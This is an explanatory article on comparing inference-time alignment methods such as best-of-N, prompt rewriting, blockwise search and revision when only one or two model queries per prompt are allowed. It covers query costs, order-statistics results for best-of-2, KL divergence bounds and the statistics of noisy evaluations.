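# Comparing alignment methods when only one or two model queries are allowed per prompt

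## Aligning a model at the moment of use, and what a query budget is

Inference-time alignment is a group of methods for bringing a language model's answers closer to what people want without changing the model itself. "Alignment" here means that the answers are correct, helpful, harmless, or in the style a particular user asked for. "Inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training one.

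The older way to align a model is to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a scoring model to those judgements, and then adjust the language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights using the same kind of judgements but without a separate scoring model. In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) object that training takes a lot of computation and can change the model in unintended ways that are hard to see.

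A simpler obstacle for many users is that they do not have the model's weights. The companies behind the strongest models mostly sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send a prompt and get text back. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that has collected feedback from drivers and wants to improve an in-car assistant running on another company's model. The manufacturer can send prompts and read responses, but it cannot access the weights and typically cannot see the probability the model assigned to its response.

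Some providers let customers train models through the API, but OpenAI, one of the largest, is phasing this option out. It stopped taking new customers for self-serve fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

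### The basic terms, on one prompt

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, illustrate their method with the prompt "What are some of the best universities for studying robotics?" They drew four responses from a language model, and a second model scored them −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The lowest-scoring response named one university, and the highest-scoring response named five.

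The model that wrote the four responses is the reference model, which is the unmodified model from the provider. It picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt usually gets a different response each time, and in the mathematics the reference model is a probability distribution over responses. The model that scored the responses is a reward model. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so that the response people preferred gets the higher score. As a result, its scores rank the responses to one prompt but are not comparable across prompts, as Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. Here −0.3 was the best of the four scores, but it might be a poor score for a response to a question about cooking.

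When a method uses a number like this to choose among responses, the number is a proxy score for the true reward, the outcome people care about. For the robotics prompt, the true reward could be whether a prospective student finds the list accurate and useful. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) mentions others, such as whether a proof gets past a proof checker or a program passes its tests. The response with the highest proxy score may not have the highest true reward. A reward model might score the list of five universities higher because it is longer, even if two of the five have weak robotics departments. Schweisthal and colleagues found this kind of mismatch on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. As they chose from more responses for each problem, the winner's proxy score kept rising, while the share of correct answers could peak and then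 fall.

A policy is any rule that turns a prompt into a response. The reference model on its own is a policy, and "draw four responses and return the one with the highest score" is another. The policy value is the average true reward that the rule earns:

V(π) = E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>y∼π(·|x)</sub> [ r*(x, y) ]

Here x is a prompt from the population that users send, y is a response from the policy π to x, and r* is the true reward. If r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is the share of prompts that the policy answers correctly. Comparing two alignment methods means estimating the difference between the values of their policies.

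### The families of methods

Best-of-N draws N independent responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With N = 4, it returns the list of five universities for the robotics prompt. With only the first two responses, it would have returned the answer that scored −5.2.

In prompt rewriting, a prompt optimiser, usually a smaller language model, rewords the request before it reaches the main model. The robotics question, for example, might become a request for five universities with a sentence on what each is known for. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, trained such a rewriter on human preferences and reported a 22% increase in win rate for ChatGPT against the same model with the original prompts, and 10% for GPT-4. Those models are old now, but the result shows that a method can help without drawing extra responses. Nakamura, Mahmud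 and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs on a Budget*, add a prefilter. The optimiser writes many rewordings, a scorer that needs little compute estimates how well each would do, and only the most promising ones reach the main model.

Step-by-step search intervenes while the model is writing the response. The model writes several versions of a short block of text, a reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the search continues from the best one. Beam search continues from several unfinished responses instead of one. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, found that it helps to try more versions of the opening, for instance six versions of the first block, then three, two and one of the next three blocks, rather than three of each. Both schedules generate twelve blocks, about as much text as three complete responses.

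Revision after feedback is meant to improve finished responses. In the method of Li, Hu and colleagues, the model compares its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, writes a critique of the difference, turns the critique into suggestions, and writes new responses that follow them. The method is adaptive, meaning that each query depends on the results of earlier ones, so the rounds have to run one after another.

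Another group of methods acts on every word. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes them as adding a weighted reward to the log-probability of each possible next word and sampling from the adjusted distribution. They need the model's next-word probabilities, so the car manufacturer with its text-only interface usually cannot use them.

A method can also combine the families by rewriting the prompt and then drawing several responses to the new version. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) warns that optimising the prompt without considering how many responses the method will draw can lead to substantial misalignment.

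### What a query is and what it costs

A query is one call to the response model that returns one complete response. The query budget, N, is the number of queries a method may make for one prompt in actual use. Running the prompt optimiser or the reward model does not count towards N. Nakamura and colleagues defend that choice for their own setting because the optimiser is small enough to run locally or on cheap servers, they treat the cost of scoring as negligible, and calls to the large commercial model make up most of the bill. Ignoring the scoring cost becomes less reasonable as the reward model gets larger. N also does not depend on response length, so a one-line reply and a ten-page reply each count as one query.

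The most obvious reason to restrict a method to one or two queries per prompt is price. As of November 2026, the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest public models, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. A 500-token prompt with a 1,000-token response therefore costs 4.4 cents. For a million such prompts, one query each costs $44,000, two cost $88,000, and best-of-16 costs about $700,000, before any discount for repeated input. Raman and colleagues note that best-of-N might need an N as large as 10,000 to compete with methods that train the weights, which would cost $440 for a single prompt at this price.

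Waiting time is a separate consideration and does not simply grow with N. Independent responses can run in parallel, so best-of-N may take little longer than one response if the server has room. Jacobson and colleagues explain that it still takes somewhat longer because a batch finishes only when its longest response does, and on a busy server some responses have to queue. Search and revision add more delay because each round must wait for the one before. Jacobson and colleagues limit their own method to two rounds because, they say, more would be too slow for a live service. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, add that delay matters especially for AI agents, which issue many queries per task. Anthropic also charges for speed, selling a mode of the same model that is up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price.

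Energy use is a weaker reason for an individual user to limit queries. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would need to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. Energy matters more to an operator. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimate that a service answering a billion queries a day uses 0.7 gigawatt-hours daily. A second query for every prompt would roughly double that. Energy use also rises with the length of the response. In the same paper, a median query on a very large model uses 0.31 watt-hours, and one that is fifteen times longer uses 3.91.

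### Queries, prompts and repeated runs

The query budget, N, is the maximum number of queries a method may make for each user prompt. It doesn't measure how thoroughly the method has been tested. Testing involves two other numbers: n, the number of prompts in the test, and k, the number of times the evaluator runs the whole method on each prompt. If the method always uses its full budget, the evaluation takes N × n × k queries. For example, testing a method with N = 2 on 1,000 prompts, with five runs each, takes 10,000 queries, even though the method makes at most two when a user submits a prompt.

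N and k are the easiest to mix up, because both involve asking the model the same thing several times. The four robotics responses can serve as an example of either. If they are k = 4 runs of a method with N = 1, a user of that method gets only one response, so the evaluator averages the four scores and reports about −3.9. If they are one run of best-of-4, the user gets the winner, and the evaluator reports −0.3. The policies are different even though the text and the number of queries are the same. An evaluator who ran a one-query method five times and reported the best run would have measured a five-query method without saying so.

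A small N does not by itself mean little evidence, since a method with N = 1 can run on ten thousand prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the usual formula for the standard error, the typical distance between the measured share and the real one, to language-model tests. For a model that gets half its answers right on n prompts, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). That is about 4 percentage points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, a common test of coding ability, and half a point on ten thousand prompts. A best-of-100 method tested on 50 prompts would use 5,000 queries, half as many as the one-query test on ten thousand prompts, and its standard error at the same accuracy would be 7 points.

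More runs also can't replace more prompts. Repeating the robotics question a hundred times would show very precisely how a method handles that question, but not how it handles others.

The original papers don't share a common notation. Wang uses N for the number of test questions and K for the number of repeated runs. Nakamura and colleagues use K for the number of response queries and N for the number of rewordings that go through the prefilter. Raman and colleagues use B for the budget per prompt and K for the number of prompts that share a total budget. "N = 100" can therefore describe a very small test or a method that needs a great deal of computation.

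### Two meanings of "offline"

Most comparisons of these methods happen offline, and the word has two meanings.

More commonly, "offline" means that no live users take part. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) counts fixed test sets and automatic checks as offline evaluation, and A/B tests and monitoring of a running product as online evaluation. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behavior. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe an offline substitute for such tests at Meta. Each candidate version of an assistant answers the same 4,832 stored cases, and a classifier estimates from each answer how likely a user is to return within six hours. A further step, fitted to past experiments, converts the difference in scores into a predicted effect on engagement.

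The Meta researchers checked their test against 113 comparisons from eight later live experiments. The full procedure reached an F1 score of 81.1% (F1 combines the share of its calls that were right with the share of real effects it caught) and never predicted an improvement where the experiment found a decline, or the reverse. On the same test cases and answers, the classifier's raw score, without the conversion step, reached an F1 of 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times. A fixed prompt set is therefore only as reliable as the scoring method used with it. The target was engagement, which is quite different from correctness or helpfulness.

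Schweisthal and colleagues work offline in the narrower sense, where the evaluator reuses existing responses. For GSM8K, they had 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 test problems, about 675,000 in all. Without querying the model again, an evaluator can use these responses to work out how well best-of-2 or best-of-50 would have done. Schweisthal and colleagues also treat a harder case, closer to the car manufacturer's, where the log holds only one response and one observed reward per prompt, so the evaluator has to estimate the value of best-of-N statistically.

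An evaluation can be offline in the first sense but not in the second. For example, a new candidate for the Meta assistant has no log before its launch, so it has to answer all 4,832 cases afresh. Evaluating a new prompt rewriter also requires new responses, because the rewriter sends the model wordings that nobody has sent before. Best-of-N, by contrast, picks from responses to the original prompt, which may well be stored already.

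## What each method becomes with one or two queries

With one query, several of these methods become identical. Best-of-N with N = 1 returns its only response whatever the score, so it is equivalent to the reference model. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among several responses, has only one answer to return. A revision method returns its first draft because it has no query left for revising it.

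Beam search of width 1 keeps one unfinished response and writes one continuation at each step, so there is nothing to choose between and the scorer has no effect on the answer. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on 5,975 reasoning questions with two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, and the other was a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual steps of a solution. At width 1, their three models had success rates of 71.3%, 59.7% and 42.4% with perplexity, and 71.7%, 59.2% and 42.3% with the process reward model. The small differences between the scorers are due to chance.

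The schedules of Quamar and colleagues try more versions of the opening than of later blocks, using T × K block samples in total for a response of T blocks. If K is 1, each block needs one of the T samples, so none are left to try extra versions of the opening.

What remains is whatever happens before the query. A prompt optimiser can still reword the request, and a prefilter can still compare a hundred rewordings and pass on one, because neither step uses a response query. Earlier training can make a difference too. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* mentions projects that train a model to produce in one response roughly what best-of-N would have picked. They need the weights, so the car manufacturer can't use them, but it could test several fixed instructions on old driver questions and deploy the best one. (Methods that act on every word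 also work within a single response.)

If two text-only methods still score differently at N = 1, they sent different prompts, one of them made uncounted queries, or the gap is due to chance.

### What a second response is worth

A method needs at least two queries to choose between responses or react to one. For best-of-N, the effect of each extra query follows from order statistics, the branch of probability that deals with random draws sorted by size.

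Rank all the possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, and assume that no two have the same score. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner of N draws scores no higher than y only if all N draws do, which has probability F(y)<sup>N</sup>. Subtracting the chance that all N score lower than y leaves the chance that y itself wins. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it in this form:

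π<sub>N</sub>(y) = F(y)<sup>N</sup> − F⁻(y)<sup>N</sup>

For N = 2 this factors, because F(y) − F⁻(y) is just the reference model's own probability of producing y:

π<sub>2</sub>(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) × [F(y) + F⁻(y)]

Best-of-2 multiplies the probability of each response by a number between 0 and 2. Responses near the top of the ranking become almost twice as likely, those in the middle stay about as likely as before, and those at the bottom almost never appear. This limits what a second query can do. If the reference model produces a brilliant answer once in a thousand tries, best-of-2 produces it about twice in a thousand.

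The win rate is the chance that the method's response beats a fresh response from the reference model, with ties counting as half. If N + 1 responses are drawn, N for best-of-N and one for the reference model, each is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1), or 2/3 for N = 2. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is a maximum, since ties lower the win rate. These wins are measured by the proxy score, and people judging the same pairs might see a smaller advantage or none.

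If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the larger of two draws is on average 0.564 standard deviations above the mean, according to a University of Washington table. This is half the average distance between two draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives as 1.128 standard deviations. The four robotics scores have a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a second query would raise the proxy score on that prompt by roughly 1.5 on average.

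| N | Highest possible win rate | Highest possible KL divergence (nats) | Score gain, if normal (standard deviations) | Success with a perfect selector, if one response succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.193 | 0.564 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.636 | 1.029 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.403 | 1.539 | 0.97 |

The first extra query is the most valuable one. Best-of-2 already gets more than a third of the score gain of best-of-10.

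### KL divergence, and why the usual formula is only a bound

The KL divergence in the table measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model. It is based on the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses, measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical. A value of 0.193 means that a typical best-of-2 response is about 1.2 times as likely under best-of-2 as under the reference model. Researchers report the divergence because a policy that stays close to the reference model probably keeps most of that model's other abilities. They often compare methods by the win rate each reaches at a given divergence.

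Beirami and colleagues show that ln N − (N−1)/N, which many papers treat as the exact divergence of best-of-N, is an upper bound. The formula would be exact if every draw had a distinct place on a continuous ranking. But real models sometimes give the same response twice, and the formula counts choosing between the copies as divergence even though it doesn't change the output.

Their example is a model with only two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, where 1 is better. Best-of-2 returns 0 only if both draws are 0, so it returns 1 three quarters of the time. The exact divergence is

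¾ ln(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ ln(¼ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.131

compared with 0.193 from the formula. The win rate is 0.625, also short of the 2/3 maximum. As N grows, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693, while the formula rises without limit.

The size of the formula's error depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error at N = 2 is at most four times the probability of the most likely response. For a paragraph of advice, where no exact wording has more than a one in a thousand chance, the error is at most 0.004. For "What is the capital of France?", where one response can be very likely, the formula can be quite inaccurate. It overstates how far best-of-N has drifted, so published comparisons that use it are, if anything, biased against best-of-N.

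### How good the selector has to be

Suppose each response is either right or wrong, and right with probability p. A perfect selector fails only if both responses are wrong, so best-of-2 succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)², which turns 0.30 into 0.51. Real selectors are worse than that, and with two responses it is easy to see by how much. The selector matters only when exactly one response is right. If it picks the right one in a share q of those cases, the success rate is

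p² + 2p(1−p)q

With p = 0.30, this is 0.09 + 0.42q. A selector that is right 80% of the time gives 0.43. One that picks at random gives 0.30, the same as a single query, and one that is wrong more than half the time gives less than that.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a closely related measure of reward model error, which is how often the proxy score and the true reward disagree about which of two reference-model responses is better. Best-of-2 makes this comparison once per prompt. Sriraman and Block prove that if this error is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate under mild conditions.

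*CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replayed several methods on stored responses to mathematics and reasoning problems. The variant that uses the least compute takes two responses and has a small judge model score both. If the two answers differ, the vote is tied, so the method picks the one with the higher score. Accuracy averaged 78.9%, against 75.7% for a single response, which is a modest gain for twice as many responses.

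The jump from 0.30 to 0.51 also assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success. If a model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, a second query gains nothing even with a perfect selector. Differences in success rates across questions can also mean that the best prompt for one query is not the best for two. In an example from *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization*, one instruction gives a 40% success rate on one question and 90% on another, while a second instruction gives 62% on both. With one query, the first instruction is ahead, 65% to 62%. The paper shows that the order reverses under majority voting with ten responses. With a perfect selector, two queries are enough to reverse it. The first instruction reaches 81.5% and the second 85.6%, because the first had little left to gain on the question with 90% success.

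### Votes, searches and revisions with two queries

Majority voting gains nothing from a second query. If the two answers agree, the vote returns that answer, and if they differ, the method picks one at random. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) considers a model that is right 60% of the time and has only one possible wrong answer. Two votes are right with probability 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60, the same as one vote, and a third raises this to 0.648. Weighting votes by confidence can help with only two queries. In the paper's thought experiment, where correct answers always carry twice the weight of wrong ones, two votes would be right with probability 0.84, but the method is then best-of-2 with a confidence score as its selector.

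Beam search of width 2 generates more text than two responses. In Dalal and colleagues' version, each of the two unfinished responses gets two continuations per step, so the search generates up to 96 candidates over 24 steps, while a single response has at most 24 steps. The fair comparison is therefore closer to best-of-4 than to best-of-2. The benefit of the wider search again depends on the selector. Going from width 1 to width 2 raised the success rates by 2.1, 4.2 and 8.5 percentage points with the process reward model, but all three rates fell slightly with perplexity.

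Blockwise search can make more selections than best-of-2 while generating the same amount of text, two responses' worth. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that blockwise selection among K candidates is the same as best-of-K when one block is as long as the whole response. With 16-token blocks instead of 256-token blocks, four candidates per block reached a higher reward on the worst-served objective than best-of-16. With two candidates per 16-token block, a 256-token response would involve sixteen choices between short pieces, whereas best-of-2 makes one choice between complete responses. The schedules of Quamar and colleagues can also divide samples unevenly among blocks at this budget. With four blocks and eight block samples, they allow five versions of the opening block and one of each later block.

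Revision at N = 2 means one draft and one revised version. The method of Li, Hu and colleagues from the robotics example can't run in its original form because it compares a high-scoring draft with a low-scoring one before revising, which takes at least three responses. A simpler method could criticise a single draft and ask for a second. If it then returns whichever version scores higher, it benefits from selection as well as feedback, so the natural baseline is best-of-2.

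With two queries, prompt rewriting can send its best rewording twice or its two best rewordings once each. The second option gives more variety, but it helps only if the second-best rewording is nearly as good as the best.

### How an equal budget can be unequal

The replay by Zhou and colleagues shows how much the comparison depends on what one counts, such as responses or parameter-weighted tokens. Majority voting here uses four responses. CoBa-Routed-Light uses two responses and the small judge, while CoBa-Routed uses two to four responses and also sends two of them to a larger judge. Parameter-weighted tokens multiply each token by the size, in billions of parameters, of the model that processed it.

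| Average per problem | Majority vote of 4 | CoBa-Routed-Light | CoBa-Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 4 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Model calls of all kinds | 4.00 | 3.97 | 5.48 |
| Tokens | 32,600 | 24,100 | 36,400 |
| Parameter-weighted tokens | 382,800 | 252,900 | 392,400 |
| Measured latency (seconds) | 818 | 409 | 612 |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 78.9% | 82.9% |

Voting beats the judge-based method by 1.7 points when both use the same number of model calls, but loses by 2.3 points when both use nearly the same number of parameter-weighted tokens. A paper could accurately call either comparison "equal budget".

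In the table's latency row, one response took 201 seconds, four took 818 and sixteen took 3,270, so the times add up as if the responses had been generated one after another. On a server that generates them in parallel, voting would be much faster and might well beat both alternatives.

Even the number of response queries can be ambiguous. Raman and colleagues write that their method needs only two calls to the model, but they mean two parallel batches, each of which can contain many responses. Their budget is also an average over a group of prompts, so the method can use fewer queries on easy prompts and more on hard ones. A cap of two queries on every prompt is stricter than an average of two. For search, the total number of calls depends on the number of steps as well as the calls per step. Four calls per step over four steps is 16 calls, so the fair comparison is with best-of-16. The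 blockwise search with 16 blocks and two candidates for each would take 32 calls through a text-only interface, if the provider allows customers to continue an unfinished response at all.

Optimiser and scorer calls can also add up, although they aren't counted in N. Nakamura and colleagues, for instance, match their methods on 128 optimiser calls and one response query. Scoring takes a lot of compute when the judge writes out its reasoning, and *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) includes such judging in its cost per question, along with any scoring of unfinished solutions during a search. In one of its methods, a judge scores N responses in groups of K over M rounds, which takes MN/K calls. Scoring two responses together over four rounds would take four calls of up to 32,000 tokens each, so the judging could easily use more tokens than the answers.

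Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, found that fixing the compute budget changes which method performs best. At the same budget, voting combined with a verifier that outputs only a score was up to 15.3% more accurate on a set of competition mathematics problems than verifiers that write out a judgement.

N also leaves out calls in which the large model criticises its own draft, because they return no response for the user, but the provider charges for them like any other call. At the earlier prices for Claude Fable 5.2, with a 500-token prompt and 1,000-token responses, best-of-2 costs 8.8 cents, or 8.4 if the provider bills the prompt only once for both responses. A draft, a 200-token critique and a revision also have N = 2 but cost about 11.8 cents, because the later calls have to read the earlier text.

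*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It compared several elaborate reasoning methods with plain majority voting, giving each the same budget of about 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. In one method, six copies of a model debated for three rounds, using 18 queries and reading one another's answers in each new round. Voting matched or beat this method and a self-correcting one on all five datasets, and the difference was larger when the budget was measured in tokens. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete, but the advantage a method gains from longer inputs and extra calls is just as easy to overlook with newer models.

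### Which count suits which use

For a customer who pays by the token, the right measure is the total cost of input and output tokens, each at its own price, across every model involved. Wang and colleagues preferred the plain total of tokens, partly because many providers charged the same for input and output at the time. When output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as for Fable 5.2, a plain total makes methods that use many input tokens look too expensive compared with methods that generate a lot of output.

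In a live chat, the user mostly notices the delay, so the number of sequential rounds matters more than the number of responses. According to *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), most of the delay added by best-of-2 comes from the reward model, which can run at the same time as the safety filters. Huang and colleagues, in their work on latency, score the trade-off by subtracting a penalty for each token and each second from the accuracy. The user sets both penalties, and could set the time penalty to zero for an overnight batch job.

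An operator who runs its own models pays for hardware rather than for each call. Token count multiplied by parameter count is a rough guide to that cost, because larger models need more computation per token.

Some services set a strict limit per request, and *BOSS* (2026) describes how to enforce one in tokens. Before each call, the system calculates the most tokens the call could use (the prompt plus the longest allowed response) and makes the call only if the request's total would stay within the limit. The number of responses then varies by prompt, so a fixed N no longer describes the method.

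Counting response queries makes most sense when one large model accounts for most of the cost and its responses are of similar length. The count is also practical because an evaluator knows it before running anything. Theoretical work often uses it too. Sriraman and Block, for example, measure efficiency only by the number of responses drawn from the reference model and do not count scoring.

Comparing methods by query count hides one strong competitor, a single longer response. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) studies when a system should check an answer it has already produced, and its most important baseline turned out to be giving the model more room to think in the first place. Two 1,000-token responses and one 2,000-token response use about the same compute, but the first counts as N = 2 and the second as N = 1. The paper also recommends reporting how often methods that revise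 or replace answers change a correct one, since average accuracy can rise while some users get worse answers than before.

Work done once before deployment should be counted separately from the queries made for each prompt. If the car manufacturer uses 10,000 queries to choose an instruction and then serves a million prompts with it, the choice adds a hundredth of a query to each prompt. If it serves only a thousand prompts, the choice adds ten queries to each, and best-of-10 without any tuning would have used fewer queries overall.

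## How noisy a one-query comparison is, and how to reduce the noise

Suppose the car manufacturer tries a new instruction on one driver's question and the assistant answers correctly. This success rules out very little. If the assistant fails on the question with probability f, then m runs in a row all succeed with probability (1 − f)<sup>m</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which that probability drops to 5%:

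f<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/m</sup>

The bound is 95% after one success, 78% after two, 26% after ten, and 1% after about 300.

A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Another scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

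An average over many prompts is much easier to estimate, because lucky and unlucky runs on different prompts partly cancel. This is why the earlier example, with one run on each of ten thousand prompts, had a standard error of only half a point. Comparing two policy values requires only such averages.

### Data noise, prediction noise and pairing

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. The result of a comparison can then vary for two reasons. The first is data noise, because a different sample of prompts might have favoured the other method. The second is prediction noise, because the same methods would give different responses if run again on the same prompts.

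In a paired comparison, both methods answer the same prompts. The evaluator subtracts one score from the other on each prompt and averages the differences. Some prompts are hard for every method, and the subtraction cancels this shared difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 across questions. Pairing then cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third without extra queries.

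With n prompts and k runs of each method on each prompt, the variance of the average difference is

Var = (σ²<sub>data</sub> + σ²<sub>pred</sub> / k) / n

The data variance, σ²<sub>data</sub>, measures how much the expected gap between the methods differs from prompt to prompt. It is zero if one method is better by the same amount on every prompt. The prediction variance, σ²<sub>pred</sub>, measures how much the gap on a fixed prompt changes from run to run. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

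The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for three designs. In the first results column, prediction noise is by far the larger of the two values, and in the second the values are swapped.

| Design | Runs per method | σ²<sub>data</sub> = 0.04, σ²<sub>pred</sub> = 0.30 | σ²<sub>data</sub> = 0.30, σ²<sub>pred</sub> = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one run each | 300 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
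| 300 prompts, two runs each | 600 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 600 prompts, one run each | 600 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

If the evaluator can run each method M = n × k times, the formula becomes σ²<sub>data</sub>/n + σ²<sub>pred</sub>/M. The second term depends only on the total number of runs, while the first shrinks only with more prompts. New prompts are therefore always at least as good as repeats if they require no extra resources. In this example, though, the advantage is only a tenth of a point when prediction noise dominates.

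Fresh prompts often do cost extra, because someone has to write them and work out the right answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a test of contract understanding whose 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 each. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one run of both methods, the best number of runs per prompt is

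k = √(c × σ²<sub>pred</sub> / σ²<sub>data</sub>)

With the values from the first column, the best number of runs per prompt is about three when c = 1 and about nine when c = 10. If the manufacturer has a large archive of driver questions and an automatic scorer, c is close to zero, so one run per prompt is best.

### Experiments on fresh prompts and repeats

In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured this trade-off in a paired comparison of two versions of an agent that answered factual questions by searching the web. One version planned all its searches in advance, while the other adapted them to earlier results. The researchers tested three designs, using about 34 million tokens on each. With 446 questions and two search runs per question, the standard error was 1.03 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. With 298 questions and three search runs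 per question, it was 1.18. The third design had 174 questions and two search runs per question, and the model wrote five answers from each set of documents it found. Its standard error was 1.54, because writing more answers from the same documents doesn't reduce the noise from the search, and it used tokens that could have gone to more questions.

The 446-question and 174-question designs used equal numbers of tokens but differed in cost, because the first needed 5,435 search requests and the second needed 2,128. After counting both model and search fees, the researchers could not establish which of the two gave more precision per dollar.

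In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that running every question three times on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that added questions first. About 80% of the variance came from differences between questions, which pairing could not cancel because the experiment estimated accuracy rather than the difference between two methods. The disadvantage of repeats should usually be smaller in a paired comparison.

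Messing's design used all 200 available questions and then varied the wording of the instructions. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. An evaluator who tests each method with only one wording can't reduce the error due to wording by adding prompts or runs.

Sometimes the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of prompts, such as the 50 questions that drivers ask most often. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the data term of the variance by 1 − n/N<sub>0</sub> when the test uses a random subset of n prompts from a list of N<sub>0</sub>. When the test includes the whole list, data noise disappears and only repeats can improve the estimate. The result then applies only to the prompts on that list.

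### Measuring the noise with two runs

The evaluator needs at least two runs per prompt to tell how much of the noise comes from the choice of prompts and how much from randomness between runs. Suppose a method gets half the prompts right. It might always solve one half and never the other, or it might have a 50% chance on every prompt. One run can't distinguish these cases. If the method is run again, no results change in the first case, and about half change in the second.

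If s₁ and s₂ are the scores from two independent runs on one prompt, the variance of their difference is twice the variance of a single score. Half the squared difference, (s₁ − s₂)²/2, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the prediction variance on that prompt. The evaluator averages this estimate over all prompts. For right-or-wrong scores, the average is half the share of prompts on which the two runs disagree. If each method gives different results in its two runs on 30% of the prompts, each has a prediction variance of 0.15. When the evaluator subtracts one method's score from the other's, these variances add up to the 0.30 in the table.

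To estimate the data variance, the evaluator averages the two differences on each prompt, computes the variance of these averages across prompts, and subtracts σ²<sub>pred</sub>/2. Without the subtraction, the example would give 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19, almost five times the true data variance. Wang tested the same correction with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without the correction, the estimated variances were off by about 70%, even when resampling expanded the test to 2,000 questions.

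Two runs are the minimum, and they give quite a rough estimate of the data variance. On 100 prompts with the variances above, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.04, which is as large as the data variance itself. Ning and colleagues had this problem with 48 questions. With two search runs per question, they attributed 69.5% of the variance of a single result to differences between questions and 16.5% to the search. With five runs, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%.

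For planning a test, a cheap compromise is to run a few hundred prompts twice and the rest once.

### How large the noise is in practice

Across many tests, Wang compared every pair of models with similar scores, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each question, enough to measure both kinds of noise. The public results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, contained only one answer per task, so Wang could measure only the total noise.

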